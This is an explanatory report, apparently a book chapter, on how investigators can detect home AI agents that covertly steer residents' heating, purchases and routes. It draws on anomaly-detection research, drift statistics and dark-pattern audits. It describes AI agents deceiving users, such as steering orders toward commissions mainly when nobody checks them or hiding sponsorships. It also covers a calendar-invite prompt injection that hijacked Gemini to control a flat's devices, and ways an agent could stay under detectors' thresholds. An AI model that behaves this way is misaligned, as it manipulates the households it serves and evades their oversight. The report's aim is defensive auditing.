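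Access rules can protect residents or harm them. Stephenson and colleagues discuss a system that lets people control certain devices only when they are nearby. This could stop a former partner from changing the heating remotely, but an abuser who sets the rules could use it to lock a victim out. In their interview study, they propose that everyone who lives in a home should be able to control its devices and that anyone who has moved out should lose access. They acknowledge that children, guests and the legal ownership of devices complicate this.

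Separating records of the agent from records of the residents helps an investigation. Every adult can usually see what the agent did to the shared rooms, such as lowering the living room to 19°C, without learning much about anyone else. Bedtimes, purchases and journeys are more sensitive, so each person can record their own and show them only to the investigator, who then reports whether behaviour changed without revealing the entries. If the agent responds to motion, even a list of heating changes can reveal when someone came home, so the shared record should leave out what triggered each change.

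The investigator should ask each adult for consent separately, because someone who is afraid of a partner may agree to anything in that partner's presence. If one resident refuses, the investigator can still examine the agent's settings and instructions, or test its effect on those who did agree. If anyone seems frightened of another resident, the investigator should not begin household monitoring, even if this leaves the question about the agent unanswered.

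## Screening device records for anomalies and slow drift

Few people complain about a room that is half a degree too cool, so the investigator has to search records that look ordinary. A well-equipped home can log more than a thousand events a day, too many to read by hand. Researchers have built software to search such logs, mostly to detect intruders and broken equipment.

These detectors define what is normal in different ways. Some use the home's automation rules and the relationships between its devices. Others learn which events usually follow one another, and the newest prompt a language model to assess what is normal.

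### Rules and learned correlations

Fu, Zeng and Du (2021), in *HAWatcher*, describe a detector of the same name for Samsung's SmartThings platform. It takes in the event log, the source code of the home's automations, and the type and room of each device. It then works in four steps:

1. It extracts rules from the code, such as "if carbon dioxide rises above 950, turn on the fan".
2. It proposes other relationships that would make physical sense, for example between a lamp and a light sensor in the same room.
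3. It checks each proposal against three weeks of logs and keeps those that hold too often for chance to be a likely explanation.
4. Where a learned relationship conflicts with a rule, it keeps the rule.

In the largest of four test homes, which had two residents and 23 devices, HAWatcher narrowed 2,398 possible relationships to 130. One was that the bedroom light sensor reads "high" only when the bedroom lamp is on. When a new event arrives, HAWatcher checks whether the state of the rest of the home fits it and whether the expected next event follows within 60 seconds. If either check fails, it raises an alarm that names the broken relationship.

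Fu and colleagues simulated 62 kinds of fault and attack across the four homes. They covered bulbs with paper, cut the power to plugs and inserted false motion readings into the log. In the largest home, HAWatcher's precision (the share of alarms that were correct) averaged 97.83%, and its recall (the share of anomalies it caught) averaged 94.12%. It missed a covered bulb three times because sunlight had already lit the room.

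It raised only four false alarms in a week of 9,756 events, all caused by residents doing something unusual. Two came from one occasion when the residents stood outside the front door for more than a minute before opening it. Two standard methods that used no information about the rules or devices raised 722 and 1,116 false alarms on the same data.

An alarm such as "the fan came on although carbon dioxide was low" also gives the investigator somewhere to start. But HAWatcher depends on automations with readable code, and an agent built on a language model has no such list of rules. HAWatcher also reduces every numerical reading to "low" or "high", so a thermostat that slips from 21°C to 20°C may go undetected. Because it only learns relationships between events that are close together in time, it could not connect a cool living room at 20:45 with an early bedtime at 22:00.

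### Models of normal sequences

Someone walking from a bedroom to the hallway sets off the bedroom motion sensor, then the door sensor, then the hallway motion sensor, because they have to open the door to reach the hallway. *Aegis+* (Sikder, Babun and Uluagac, 2021) describes a detector built on this idea.

Aegis+ represents the home at each moment as a string of ones and zeros, with one digit for each sensor, device and controller. During training, it counts how often each string follows another, which gives a table of probabilities known as a Markov model. After training, it uses the table to look up the probability of each change from one string to the next. If a change never occurred in training, its probability is zero and Aegis+ sends an alert.

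The researchers collected more than 85,000 events over 15 days from 20 people in three home layouts. They then wrote malicious apps for five kinds of attack, such as flickering a light in a pattern while nobody was home, and added some broken devices. Aegis+ classified between 91% and 97% of activity correctly when one person controlled the home. It wrongly flagged 5% to 10% of normal activity, and 13% in a two-storey home with four people in control, because their movements overlapped in ways it had not encountered.

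Residents could mark an alert as harmless, and Aegis+ would then retrain itself to accept that behaviour. In the four-person home, this cut the share of normal activity flagged to 6%. Retraining is a sensible way to deal with a visiting guest, but it is risky when the suspect is an agent, because a resident who doesn't realise the agent is steering them will mark its changes as harmless too.

Later detectors replace the table with a neural network. *ARGUS* (Rieger, Chilese and colleagues, 2023) uses an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild normal sequences. It rebuilds unfamiliar sequences badly, so the size of the error serves as an anomaly score. According to TU Darmstadt's *ARGUS Paper on Detecting Stealthy Infiltration Attacks against Smart-Homes Accepted at USENIX*, ARGUS compares the score with a threshold that it recalculates as it runs, and the team tested it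 in five real homes. Rieger and colleagues report a false-positive rate (the share of normal cases flagged) of at most 0.03%. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was at least 99.64% in every home.

Both systems were designed to catch intruders, and Aegis+ is poorly suited to detecting slow steering. It records only whether a sensor reading has changed, so it treats a fall of 0.05°C the same as a fall of 5°C. It also compares each state only with the one just before it, so it cannot detect a trend that lasts three weeks.

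### Language models that read device states

A language model's general training already covers some of how homes work, so it may not need a training period in each one. *SmartBench* (Zou, Yan and colleagues, March 2026) tested 13 models on 4,400 samples, half normal and half anomalous. Some samples were snapshots of 62 devices. Others were dated lists of device changes, averaging about 400 entries, with a short description of the household such as "night shift worker". Each model had to decide whether anything was wrong, name the devices responsible and explain why.

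The researchers took normal samples from public recordings of real homes and from scenarios that GPT-5 wrote. They made the anomalies by editing normal samples, for instance to show the heater and the air conditioner on together. The 15 categories of anomaly cover faults, hazards and conflicts like this one.

On snapshots, the best model reached an F1 score of 79.3%. On lists of changes, which matter more for detecting steering, the best score was 67.6%, from Gemini 2.5 Pro. A program that called every sample anomalous would have scored 66.7%, because half of them were. Gemini 2.5 Pro came close to doing that, flagging 78% of the normal lists. GPT-5 flagged only 22% of the normal lists but missed about half of the anomalies. Even when the models correctly detected an anomaly, they often attributed it to the wrong devices.

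Developers have since released much stronger models, so these scores probably understate how well a current model could do. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt also raised the average F1 score on lists of changes to 71.2%.

To keep the benchmark's lists short, Zou and colleagues removed the intermediate steps of gradual air-conditioner adjustments and kept only the first and last settings. This preserves the total change but removes the pattern of small daily steps, which is important for detecting drift. A log prepared for a language model should include those steps or a line summarising them.

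Language models can read a mandate written in ordinary words, an advantage that SmartBench didn't test. An investigator could ask a model which log entries appear to fall outside the mandate, and should check its answers by hand. A log may contain text from outside the home, so an attacker who can plant instructions for the agent may also be able to plant them for the model checking it.

| Detector | What it needs | What causes an alert | Performance | False alarms |
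|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and correlations (Fu and colleagues) | Event log, automation code, device types and rooms | A known relationship between devices breaks | Caught 94% of simulated faults and attacks in the largest home | 4 in 9,756 events |
| Event sequences (Sikder and colleagues) | States of sensors, devices and controllers over time | A change that never occurred in training | 91–97% accuracy with one person in control | 5–10% of normal activity, before feedback |
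| Language models (Zou and colleagues) | Lists of device changes and a description of the household | The model judges that something is wrong | Best F1 score of 67.6% | 22–78% of normal lists, depending on the model |

The figures in the table are not directly comparable, because each team counted different things. All three tests used faults and attacks, and none included an agent that makes a permitted change at a moment that suits someone other than the user. The accuracy figures therefore don't measure how often a detector would catch covert influence.

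### The calendar invitation in Tel Aviv

A 2025 demonstration is much closer to what these detectors are designed to catch. In a controlled test, researchers used a calendar invitation to make Google's Gemini assistant operate devices in a Tel Aviv flat. The lights went out, the shutters over four living-room and kitchen windows began to rise together, and the boiler came on. The residents had not triggered or scheduled any of this, according to OODA Loop's *Hackers Hijacked Google's Gemini AI With a Poisoned Calendar Invite*. *Smart home hacked using Gemini AI* (2025), a notice from Spain's cybersecurity institute INCIBE, describes it as the first documented case of manipulated AI causing physical actions in this way.

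None of the detectors above was running in the flat, but their designs suggest what they would have flagged. A sequence model would probably have raised an alert, because a home rarely goes from "lights on, shutters down, boiler off" to the exact opposite all at once. A detector based on correlations might have flagged the shutters rising without the event that normally comes first, such as someone pressing a button. A language model might have flagged the lights going out while people were at home. An investigator would still have needed a record of where the commands came from to trace any of these alerts back to the invitation.

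Gemini's use of the boiler alone would have been much harder to detect. If Gemini had only switched it on 20 minutes early on a cold morning, the log would have shown an authorised assistant heating water at roughly the usual time.

### A worked example of drift

Suppose an agent lowers the living room's average evening setpoint (the temperature the thermostat aims for) by 0.05°C a day for 21 days, a total of 1.05°C. Residents' own adjustments also make the setpoint vary from day to day, with a standard deviation of 0.5°C.

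An alarm that compares each evening with the one before will almost certainly miss this drift. Two ordinary evenings differ by a random amount with a standard deviation of about 0.7°C, so the threshold has to be around 2°C to avoid constant false alarms. The agent's daily step is about 0.05°C, a fortieth of that threshold.

A cumulative sum works better because it adds up small deviations in the same direction. Each day, the investigator calculates:

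> S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + deviation − k)

S(t) is the running total on day t and starts at zero. The deviation is how far the setpoint has fallen below the baseline, so a cooler evening counts as positive. Subtracting the allowance k, here 0.25°C, every day keeps ordinary variation from accumulating. The "max" stops the total from falling below zero, since otherwise a few warm weeks could make it negative enough to hide a later fall. The alarm goes off when the total passes 2.5°C.

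Leaving out the random variation shows how the method behaves:

| Day | Fall below the fixed baseline | Added to the total that day | Running total S(t) | Fall below the previous seven days' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.25°C | 0 | 0 | 0.18°C |
| 6 | 0.30°C | 0.05°C | 0.05°C | 0.19°C |
| 10 | 0.50°C | 0.25°C | 0.75°C | 0.20°C |
| 14 | 0.70°C | 0.45°C | 2.25°C | 0.20°C |
| 15 | 0.75°C | 0.50°C | 2.75°C (alarm) | 0.20°C |

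Comparing the setpoint with a fixed baseline triggers the alarm on day 15, when the setpoint has fallen by 0.75°C and the agent has six days left.

The last column uses the average of the previous seven days as the baseline. This average falls with the setpoint but stays about four days behind it, so from day 7 the deviation is always four steps of 0.05°C, or 0.2°C. That is less than the allowance, so the running total stays at zero. If there were no random variation, the agent could keep lowering the setpoint until the house was freezing and never trigger the alarm.

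In a real home, random variation would make the alarm several days early or late, and it would also cause false alarms. With these settings and no drift, a false alarm would occur about once every two and a half years on average, if the variation is bell-shaped and each day is independent of the last. But a cold spell affects a whole week, so real days are not independent and false alarms would be more frequent. An investigator who tracks 20 such quantities should expect at least one false alarm every month or two.

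A smaller allowance catches slower drift but produces more false alarms. Any allowance also makes small lasting changes hard to catch. If an agent lowers the setpoint by 0.2°C and keeps it there, the change is too small to build up a total by itself. The alarm would go off only when random variation added to the change, about once every two months on average, and the investigator could easily dismiss it as false. An agent that can read the investigator's notes could deliberately choose a change this small. The investigator should also run a second total for changes in the opposite direction, in case an agent is warming the room.

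Waiting for evidence to accumulate can also reduce false alarms. *Detecting Compromised IoT Devices Using Autoencoders with Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2024) applies a related method to the network traffic of seven devices. An autoencoder alone flagged about 3.57% of normal traffic on average. Combining several observations before deciding cut that to about 0.5%, and the system still caught most compromised devices within ten observations. Hijacked devices behave very differently from normal ones, though, so subtler changes such as slow steering would take longer to detect.

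### When to update the baseline

A fixed baseline catches drift but goes out of date. In the Delaware experiment, even residents whose thermostats nobody reset chose settings about 0.47°C lower after four weeks of autumn. If a household made a lasting change of that size on its own, the cumulative sum above would raise an alarm on the twelfth day.

Detectors of event sequences also do badly when life in the home changes. In *Semantic-aware Graph-guided Behavior Sequences Generation with Large Language Models for Smart Homes*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained several detectors on one set of conditions and tested them on another, using three collections of real household data. When trained on winter data and tested on spring data, ARGUS had an F1 score of 60% to 65%, and about half of its alerts were false. Aegis, the forerunner of Aegis+, scored 19% to 37%. To imitate someone changing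 to night shifts, the researchers also trained on daytime records and tested on night-time ones. In two of the three collections, ARGUS then caught only about 2% of the anomalies.

The researchers were promoting a competing system, so they had little reason to get the best performance from the older ones. But that alone can't explain the large gap between these results and the 99.64% that ARGUS achieved under its original conditions. A detector that works well may become nearly useless within about two months.

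Their own system uses a language model to generate plausible spring behaviour from the winter records, then retrains the detector on it. This avoids weeks of collecting new data, and F1 scores for the change of season rose to between 86% and 93%. The system isn't suitable for detecting covert influence without further checks, because it is designed to preserve the household's existing habits. If an agent was already shaping those habits in winter, the generated spring data will include its influence.

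For a home under investigation, it is safest to keep the original baseline permanently and add new ones beside it. A rolling average is still useful for spotting sudden changes, as long as the fixed baseline stays in use for slow ones. The investigator should add a new baseline only after a change that the agent could not have caused, such as a new baby, a job with different hours or a new boiler, and should record the date and the reason. A lack of complaints does not justify a new baseline, and the software should not update the baseline by itself while the cumulative sum is above zero and rising.

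Seasonal changes need a different solution because they are gradual and can hide changes made by the agent. If the household has records from the same weeks a year earlier, the investigator can compare with those. Otherwise, the investigator can note the outdoor temperature on each evening of the baseline period and work out what setting the residents usually choose at that temperature. The deviation is then the difference between the actual setting and the one expected at that outdoor temperature. This works only within the range of weather that the baseline covers, so four weeks of records from September are of very little use for judging how a household heats its home in January.

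### How many alerts a household can handle

In a home with 300 events a day, a detector that wrongly flags 0.5% of them produces 1.5 false alerts a day, or about 45 a month. If each takes ten minutes to check, the household or its investigator will spend seven and a half hours a month checking false alerts.

The same home would have about four false alerts a month at the rate Fu and colleagues measured for HAWatcher, and more than a thousand at the rate for the worse of the two standard methods they compared it with.

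A detector's false alarm rate can be misleading unless it comes with the number of decisions the detector makes. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes a system that monitors network traffic and restricts a device's access when it finds an anomaly. It correctly flagged 97.46% of attack periods and wrongly flagged 2.92% of normal ones, or four false alarms in 137 minutes. Because the system makes a decision every minute, that rate would produce about 42 false alarms a day. Each decision covers four minutes of traffic, so consecutive decisions overlap and some of the four false alarms may have come from the same incident. Even so, disconnecting a heating system several times a day would soon cause the user more trouble than most agents would.

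People also stop reading alerts when there are too many. Sikder and colleagues found that notifications fell by 52% to 75% within five days as residents gave feedback, and they suggest ending the feedback period after the first few days. In an investigation, a tired resident who dismisses every alert will train the detector to accept whatever the agent is doing, so feedback should go to the investigator before it reaches the detector.

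A higher threshold would reduce the number of alerts, but it would hide the smallest changes first, and covert influence is likely to consist of small changes. Screening fewer things is usually better. If the concern is that cooler evenings increase takeaway orders, the investigator can monitor the agent's heating changes between 18:00 and 23:00 and ignore the garage door. Grouping alerts into one weekly summary for each device also helps, since slow drift is not an emergency. The probability that a remaining alert is true depends on how common covert influence is, as well as on the detector.

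### When the agent is part of its own baseline

All of these methods find behaviour that is unusual for a particular home or for homes in general. If an agent has steered a household since it was installed, its steering is part of that home's normal behaviour. Fu and colleagues assume that a home has few or no anomalies during training, and other detectors that learn from a home's own records depend on the same assumption.

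A detector based on correlations can learn to treat the agent's covert influence as normal and flag its absence. Suppose the agent dims the living-room light within a minute of the television coming on, because the operator rents out films. After three weeks, the detector could have learned this pattern, and it would then raise an alarm on the one evening when the agent left the light alone.

The best remedy is a baseline recorded before the agent is installed, which need not take long. In the largest home that Fu and colleagues tested, HAWatcher raised 212 false alarms in the test week after three days of training, but four after 15 days. A household about to install an agent can first leave a thermometer and a light meter running for a month, and write down bedtimes and orders. One that already has an agent may be able to recover part of a baseline from old bills, order histories or Google's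 thermostat history. An older baseline may come from another season, and a household that bought all its devices together with the agent may have none.

Comparing similar homes can reveal behaviour that looks normal within each one. *CADeSH* (Meidan, Avraham and colleagues, 2023) compared the network traffic of eight identical devices on different networks. The method was meant to allow for differences in how people use the same device, which otherwise cause many false alarms. Over 21 days, the detector wrongly flagged 1.4% of normal traffic. A researcher could similarly compare the evening temperatures that an agent chooses in different homes.

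Comparing homes that use the same operator's agent fails if the operator is steering all of its customers, because every home will show the same pattern. At least some of the comparison homes should use a different operator's agent, or no agent at all. Those households may differ in other ways, such as income or insulation, so a gap between the groups is a reason to investigate further but doesn't show that the agent caused it.

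Comparing the agent's actions with the mandate doesn't require a baseline, but it can miss slow drift. In the drift example, a thermostat that started at 21°C would end at 19.95°C and stay within the imaginary household's limits of 19–22°C every evening.

A limit on the total change would close that gap. The household could add a rule to the mandate that the agent may not lower the heating by more than 0.5°C in a month without asking. If the log shows who made each change, the investigator only needs to add up the agent's changes. Leaving out the residents' adjustments removes most of the random variation. The total would pass 0.5°C on day 11, four days before the cumulative sum raised its alarm. The limit would not catch an agent that chose 20°C on its first evening and never changed it.

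## Auditing purchases, routes and schedules with methods from dark-pattern research

A detector that looks for changes in a home's records can't flag an agent that has kept the living room at 20°C since its first evening. An investigator can instead test the agent away from the home by giving it the same job many times, changing one detail about the customer or who profits, and checking whether its choice changes. Dark-pattern researchers have long studied apps, websites and household devices by working through set tasks, and auditors can use much of the same method on agents.

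### How researchers find dark patterns

Researchers first write a codebook that lists and defines the designs they are looking for. They then use a real product to carry out scripted tasks, such as opening an account, changing the settings and cancelling, and record what appears. Two people independently label at least some of the recordings, so the team can check how closely they agree before comparing makers or types of product.

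*Dark Patterns and Consumer Protection Law for App Makers* (Dickinson, 2026) describes a common set of five types of dark pattern: nagging, obstruction, sneaking, interface interference and forced action. It cites a team that ran a program over 11,000 shopping websites and found 1,818 dark patterns, including countdown timers on 140 sites where the offer stayed open after the time ran out. It also cites another team that found at least one dark pattern in 95% of 240 popular apps.

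Dickinson considers the 95% figure a poor guide to unlawful design, because the researchers counted any design that seemed to benefit the system instead of the user. By that standard, many default settings in a home would count too. Comparing each of an agent's actions with what the household authorized is a stricter test.

Dark patterns can also arise by accident. A company may test two versions of a page and keep the one that gets more sign-ups, without noticing that it does so by confusing people. An agent trained to increase sales could likewise learn to confuse users without anyone intending it.

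### Fifty-seven devices in a mock flat

*Understanding Dark Patterns in Home IoT Devices* (Kowalczyk, Gunawan and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to 57 devices, including bulbs, cameras, speakers, televisions, a fridge and a Nest thermostat. Most were in a laboratory laid out like a studio flat. After a pilot, the team added 12 patterns to earlier codebooks. One was a feature that seems to come with the device but turns out to have further conditions.

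The researchers reset each device, opened a new account for it and put it on a separate network, so that old data and other devices could not affect the result. They then set it up, went through its features and settings, and tried to log out and delete the account. When they had to choose, they took the preselected or more prominent option, and otherwise the first one. They recorded about 20 hours of video. One researcher labelled all of it, and a second independently labelled the video for one device of each of the nine types.

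Every device had at least three different dark patterns, with an average of about ten. Counting repeats, each device had between 3 and 90. The most common patterns were preselected options and designs that made one choice stand out. About 60% of devices offered no way to delete the account in the interfaces the team visited.

The median device had 15 dark patterns, compared with 58 for Amazon's devices and 33 for Google's. Kowalczyk and colleagues caution that they had fewer devices, and different types of device, from the other three makers (Apple, Samsung and Withings), so this is not a like-for-like ranking. An audit that compares two operators' agents should therefore give both the same jobs in the same kind of home.

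The two coders often disagreed about which patterns a device contained. Their agreement score was 0.56, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They made the same decision about 90% of the time, but mostly that a pattern was absent. The published totals imply that at least one coder marked a pattern in about 107 cases and both did in only about 48. The score rose to between 0.60 and 0.67 when the team grouped the patterns into broader categories. Someone auditing an agent should use a few broad categories and report how often coders agree on the cases that at least one of them flagged.

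Kowalczyk and colleagues tested each device once, so they would have missed anything that appears only after weeks of use. The thermostat video lasts 26 minutes, which is long enough to show a preselected setting but too short to show a temperature that drifts over a month. They also left out cars and did not test several connected devices together.

### What users notice

An investigator could simply ask residents about manipulative designs if residents could reliably spot them. Owens, Gunawan and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Deceptive Design Patterns in Voice Interfaces*, surveyed 93 Americans who used smart speakers. Each participant had three short exchanges with a voice assistant, drawn at random from a set of 12, and rated how problematic each one was. The researchers had designed or chosen six of the 12 as deceptive. One came from a real Amazon Echo, which let new users join Amazon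 Prime by voice but sent them to the website to cancel.

Participants called the deceptive exchanges problematic in 41% of ratings and unproblematic in 44%, with the rest neutral. For the harmless exchanges, the figures were 8% and 85%. So people could tell the two groups apart to some extent, but they accepted a large share of the deceptive ones. Some noticed nothing, while others noticed and thought it normal, including one who compared the assistant to having "an employee of the company in your house".

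The results for single exchanges are more worrying for anyone interested in lights and heating. When a user asked which apps were installed and the assistant suggested new ones instead, 17 of 24 people objected. When the assistant played an unexplained chime that led the user to ask about notifications, only two of 24 did. In another exchange, the assistant lowered its voice for the words that would cancel a membership. Nine of 24 people found this problematic, but so did six of the 24 who heard the same words at a steady volume. That difference could easily be chance. The groups were small, and asking whether something was problematic is not quite the same as asking whether people noticed it. Still, participants seem to have objected most when the problem was in what the assistant said.

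Owens and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people who watched videos of apps or looked at screenshots missed many of the dark patterns. Dickinson adds that awareness increases considerably once someone explains the problem. An investigator should therefore treat a resident's "I never noticed anything" as very weak evidence that there was no covert influence, and ask again after explaining what to look for.

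### Coding actions that have no words

Each of the five types has a rough equivalent in an agent's behaviour.

| Type | On a screen | In an agent's actions |
|---|---|---|
| Nagging | A pop-up keeps returning after the user has refused | The agent lowers the heating again each time a resident raises it |
| Obstruction | Joining takes one click and leaving takes many | The agent accepts a new brand by voice but needs a website visit to change back |
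| Sneaking | A fee appears at the last step | The agent adds an item to the weekly order without mentioning it |
| Interface interference | The company's preferred button is larger | The agent names only one route |
| Forced action | The app works only if the user shares data | The heating schedule works only if the household joins a partner's programme |

Two coders could label these patterns in a good log, and the table will help them catch a clumsy or persistent agent. It won't help with an agent that sets the room to 19°C once and leaves it there, because a temperature, unlike an oversized "Accept" button on a screen, doesn't show which choice it is meant to encourage.

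The investigator has to find the missing direction by experiment. If the agent picks 19°C just as often when nobody profits from that choice as when a partner does, the partner's profit is probably not the reason.

### Scripted households

A scripted household is a test account with an invented history, mandate and set of devices. The auditor creates two households that differ in one trait, sends both the same requests, and varies who profits.

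Suppose two households each ask the agent to order a week's cereal for two adults for under £4. One has always opened its order summaries, and the other never has. Two brands cost the same and have similar ratings. Brand A pays the operator a commission in half the runs, and Brand B does in the other half. The table gives invented results for 100 runs in each condition.

| Household | Agent chose A when A paid | Agent chose A when B paid | Difference |
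|---|---|---|---|
| Checks its orders | 54 | 50 | 4 points |
| Never checks | 71 | 37 | 34 points |

An agent that thought Brand A was better would choose it equally often no matter who paid the commission. With 100 runs per condition, chance can easily produce a difference of up to 14 percentage points, so the difference in the first row could be due to chance. The second row shows that the commission changes the agent's choice, and the gap between the rows suggests that it does so mainly when nobody is monitoring the agent.

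Detecting small effects takes far more runs. An auditor would need nearly 10,000 runs in each condition to reliably detect a shift of two percentage points. Software can complete that many in a test environment much faster than an auditor could collect them from a family's weekly shopping.

Only the operator can switch a commission on and off. An outsider has to rely on existing differences, for example by comparing purchases before and after a partnership begins, or between countries where the brand has a deal and countries where it doesn't. These comparisons are weaker because prices or stock may also differ.

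Agents' behaviour also varies when nothing has changed, so the auditor should first repeat identical requests. *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) did this with 171 tools that return adverts to AI agents. The study sent each tool four queries in five rounds, 15 minutes apart, and measured the overlap between sets of adverts on a scale from 0 to 1. Repeating a query gave an overlap of 0.94. Changing the topic lowered it by 0.42, and asking about the same topic with an intention to buy lowered it by 0.40. The repeats provided a baseline for judging how much of each drop was ordinary variation.

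An audit should run all its conditions in the same period, in random order, on the same version of the model. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) randomly rearranged the products in a simulated shop and found that an update to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash changed the model's preference from the bottom row to the top row. An auditor who had tested one household before the update and another after it could have mistaken the change for discrimination between the households.

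A new account for an invented household has no habits for the agent to exploit, so each one needs weeks of believable history. An operator might also recognise test accounts and treat them better than real customers. Checking a few results on volunteers' real accounts would help to rule that out.

### What Alexa put in the basket

The closest real example of such an audit is of Alexa. In *Alexa, in you, I trust!*, Dash, Chakraborty and colleagues (2022) wrote a program that spoke 1,000 "buy me a…" requests to an Amazon Echo and searched Amazon's website for the same thing at the same time, using the same account, location and delivery address. The website returned a ranked list. Alexa named one product, usually gave a short reason, and added the product to the basket.

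Alexa chose the website's top product only 32% of the time. For 251 requests, it described its choice as "a top result", which 62% of the 100 people surveyed took to mean the first result. The product was the first result in 19% of those cases, and in 66 of the 251 it was not on the first page.

For 662 requests, the reason was "Amazon's Choice", which Amazon defines as highly rated, well priced and ready to ship immediately. All of these products were rated at least four out of five, but only 23% were among the five cheapest on the page, which is what most participants understood by "well priced". Dash and colleagues then took 30 requests for which Alexa and the website gave different products, and showed participants both. Participants preferred the website's product in 73% of the comparisons.

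This audit was possible because the ranked list showed what Alexa could have chosen. Dash and colleagues also repeated some searches and found the results fairly stable, so random variation is unlikely to explain most of the mismatch.

A mismatch doesn't show why Alexa chose a product, though. Alexa may have favoured products that could ship at once. The comparison also used Amazon's own ranking as its standard, so it would miss any bias that the website and Alexa share. All the requests came from one Prime account in India, and the assistant was much simpler than today's Alexa+. To test for covert influence, an auditor would repeat the comparison with Alexa+ and include Amazon's earnings on each product, which only Amazon or a regulator is likely to know.

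### Shopping agents and sponsored answers

More recent audits vary who profits. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 23 language models to recommend flights, with instructions that suggested favouring certain airlines. The researchers picked these airlines at random for each trial so that any bias a model had towards a particular airline would cancel out. Each model chose between a cheap flight and a sponsored one that cost much more.

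Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Rates ranged from 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast to 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. The researchers also varied how wealthy the customer seemed. On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight to 64% of customers whose messages suggested a well-paid job and to 49% of those who seemed poorer, a difference that an audit with only one kind of customer would have missed. In a separate test, GPT-5.1 did not disclose the sponsorship 89% of the time.

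Newer models have replaced most of these models, and the researchers supplied the instruction themselves. The results show that an operator could make an agent act as a salesperson with a sentence or two of instruction, but not that any operator has done so.

*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) reports that, as of May 2026, companies' official documents mostly described labelled adverts that are separate from the assistant's answer, as ChatGPT's are. No company had publicly described an open auction for places inside the answer.

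Adverts can also arrive through the tools an agent uses. In November 2026 Pouryousef and colleagues contacted 101,363 publicly accessible MCP services and found evidence of advertising on 0.57% of them. When they sent queries, 226 services returned adverts. Only 9.3% of those adverts carried an explicit "sponsored" label, and 65% of the links hid their destination. Even a labelled advert reaches the agent only as text, and the agent may omit the label when it reports to the user. The true share of services with advertising could be higher or lower, because the researchers could not inspect another 159,724 services that require a login.

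It is less clear that people end up worse off. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes two experiments by Salvi and colleagues with 2,012 people. A persuasive chatbot led far more people to choose a randomly sponsored e-book than ordinary search placement did. But when the researchers offered participants a dollar in place of the book, the chatbot and search groups did not differ significantly in how often they kept the book.

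Households have one easy defence, which is to ask the agent for a comparison table. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated tests of this kind on 12 models and found that this short request removed the preference for sponsored products in all of them. The request did not solve the problem of sponsored products that are harmful in themselves. If the agent writes the table before it chooses, the investigator also gets a list of the options it rejected.

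### When sellers steer the agent

Sellers can also influence an agent, so a strange order may have nothing to do with the operator. In *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, Frey and Ethayarajh (2026) looked for signs of such influence in more than six million product listings on Etsy, a marketplace for independent sellers.

GPT-5-mini read listings and decided whether to select or pass over each product. A second model then learned to predict those decisions, once with the listing's text and once without it. The improvement in prediction from including the text, measured in bits, shows how much information the text holds that a machine can use. The maximum is one bit when the two decisions are equally common. Listings from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 scored 0.645 bits. Later ones scored 0.143 bits higher, about 40% of the increase still possible.

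Frey and Ethayarajh tested several innocent explanations. Having an AI reword the older listings raised the score by only 0.019, so AI-written prose does not account for the change. The score did not rise for drug descriptions, which follow fixed templates. In a study, the listings had become no more informative to human readers.

This evidence is suggestive, but the study is observational, so it cannot prove that ChatGPT caused the change or that sellers intended it. In addition, a higher score means only that the agent's decision is easier to predict, so text that makes a poor product easier to reject also raises the score.

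Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026), in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, directly tested how nudges influence agents' choices in a simulated online grocery shop. They had 3,600 agents built on six models buy six items, choosing between two products each time. Some agents found one product already selected, while others saw a note that one product had the highest customer satisfaction. The researchers alternated which product they promoted, so an agent that ignored the nudge would choose the promoted product about half the time.

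| What the shop did | Promoted product chosen, reasoning off | Promoted product chosen, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | About 50% | About 50% |
| Preselected it | 92% | 86% |
| Said customers liked it most | 96% | 98% |

These effects are far larger than those nudges usually have on people. More reasoning made the agents slightly less likely to accept a preselected product but slightly more likely to follow other customers, so an operator can't make an agent resistant to nudges just by having it think for longer. However, the instructions gave the agents unusual freedom, asking them to pick their "preferred product" for a meal with friends without specifying a brand, budget or diet. An agent with more detailed instructions would presumably have less reason to follow the shop's nudges.

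In the imaginary household, the cereal could therefore change because a shop had ticked a box, without the operator knowing about it or earning anything from it. The family would still be eating cereal it hadn't asked for, and someone else would benefit.

To find out whether the seller, the operator or both are influencing the agent's choice, the auditor can vary the shop's page and the operator's commission separately. In some runs the agent sees the real page, and in others a plain copy with neutral descriptions and nothing preselected. If the choice changes with the page, the seller is influencing it. If the choice changes with the commission while the page stays the same, the operator's interest is influencing it.

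### A route test on 200 trips

Navigation apps such as Google Maps and Waze already sell businesses promoted pins on the map. A pin can influence where a driver stops, but the driver can see it. There is no well-known public case of an app choosing a slower road because a business paid for it, so the following test uses invented numbers.

An agent plans 200 trips on which two routes take almost the same time. One of them passes a partner's shop, and the agent chooses it 124 times. If a neutral planner would pick each route half the time, the expected count is 100. The z-score measures how far the actual count is from the expected one, in standard deviations:

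> z = (124 − 100) / √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 24 / 7.07 ≈ 3.4

Chance would produce a gap that large less than once in a thousand such tests, which looks like strong evidence of steering.

But nothing guarantees that a neutral planner would split the trips evenly. Shops like busy roads with easy access, and so do route planners. Suppose a neutral planner would pass the shop on 60% of these trips:

> z = (124 − 120) / √(200 × 0.6 × 0.4) = 4 / 6.93 ≈ 0.6

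The gap is now no longer statistically significant, since chance would produce a gap of four trips or more over half the time. At a neutral rate of 55%, z is about 2, which is borderline. The conclusion depends almost entirely on the neutral rate, which the record of journeys doesn't contain.

The list of rejected routes supplies it. For each trip, the investigator needs the predicted time of both routes at the moment the agent chose. Two very different agents could both pass the shop 124 times:

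| Agent | Trips when the shop route was faster | Trips when the shop route was slower | Total past the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probably neutral | Took it on 118 of 124 | Took it on 6 of 76 | 124 |
| Possibly steering | Took it on 94 of 96 | Took it on 30 of 104 | 124 |

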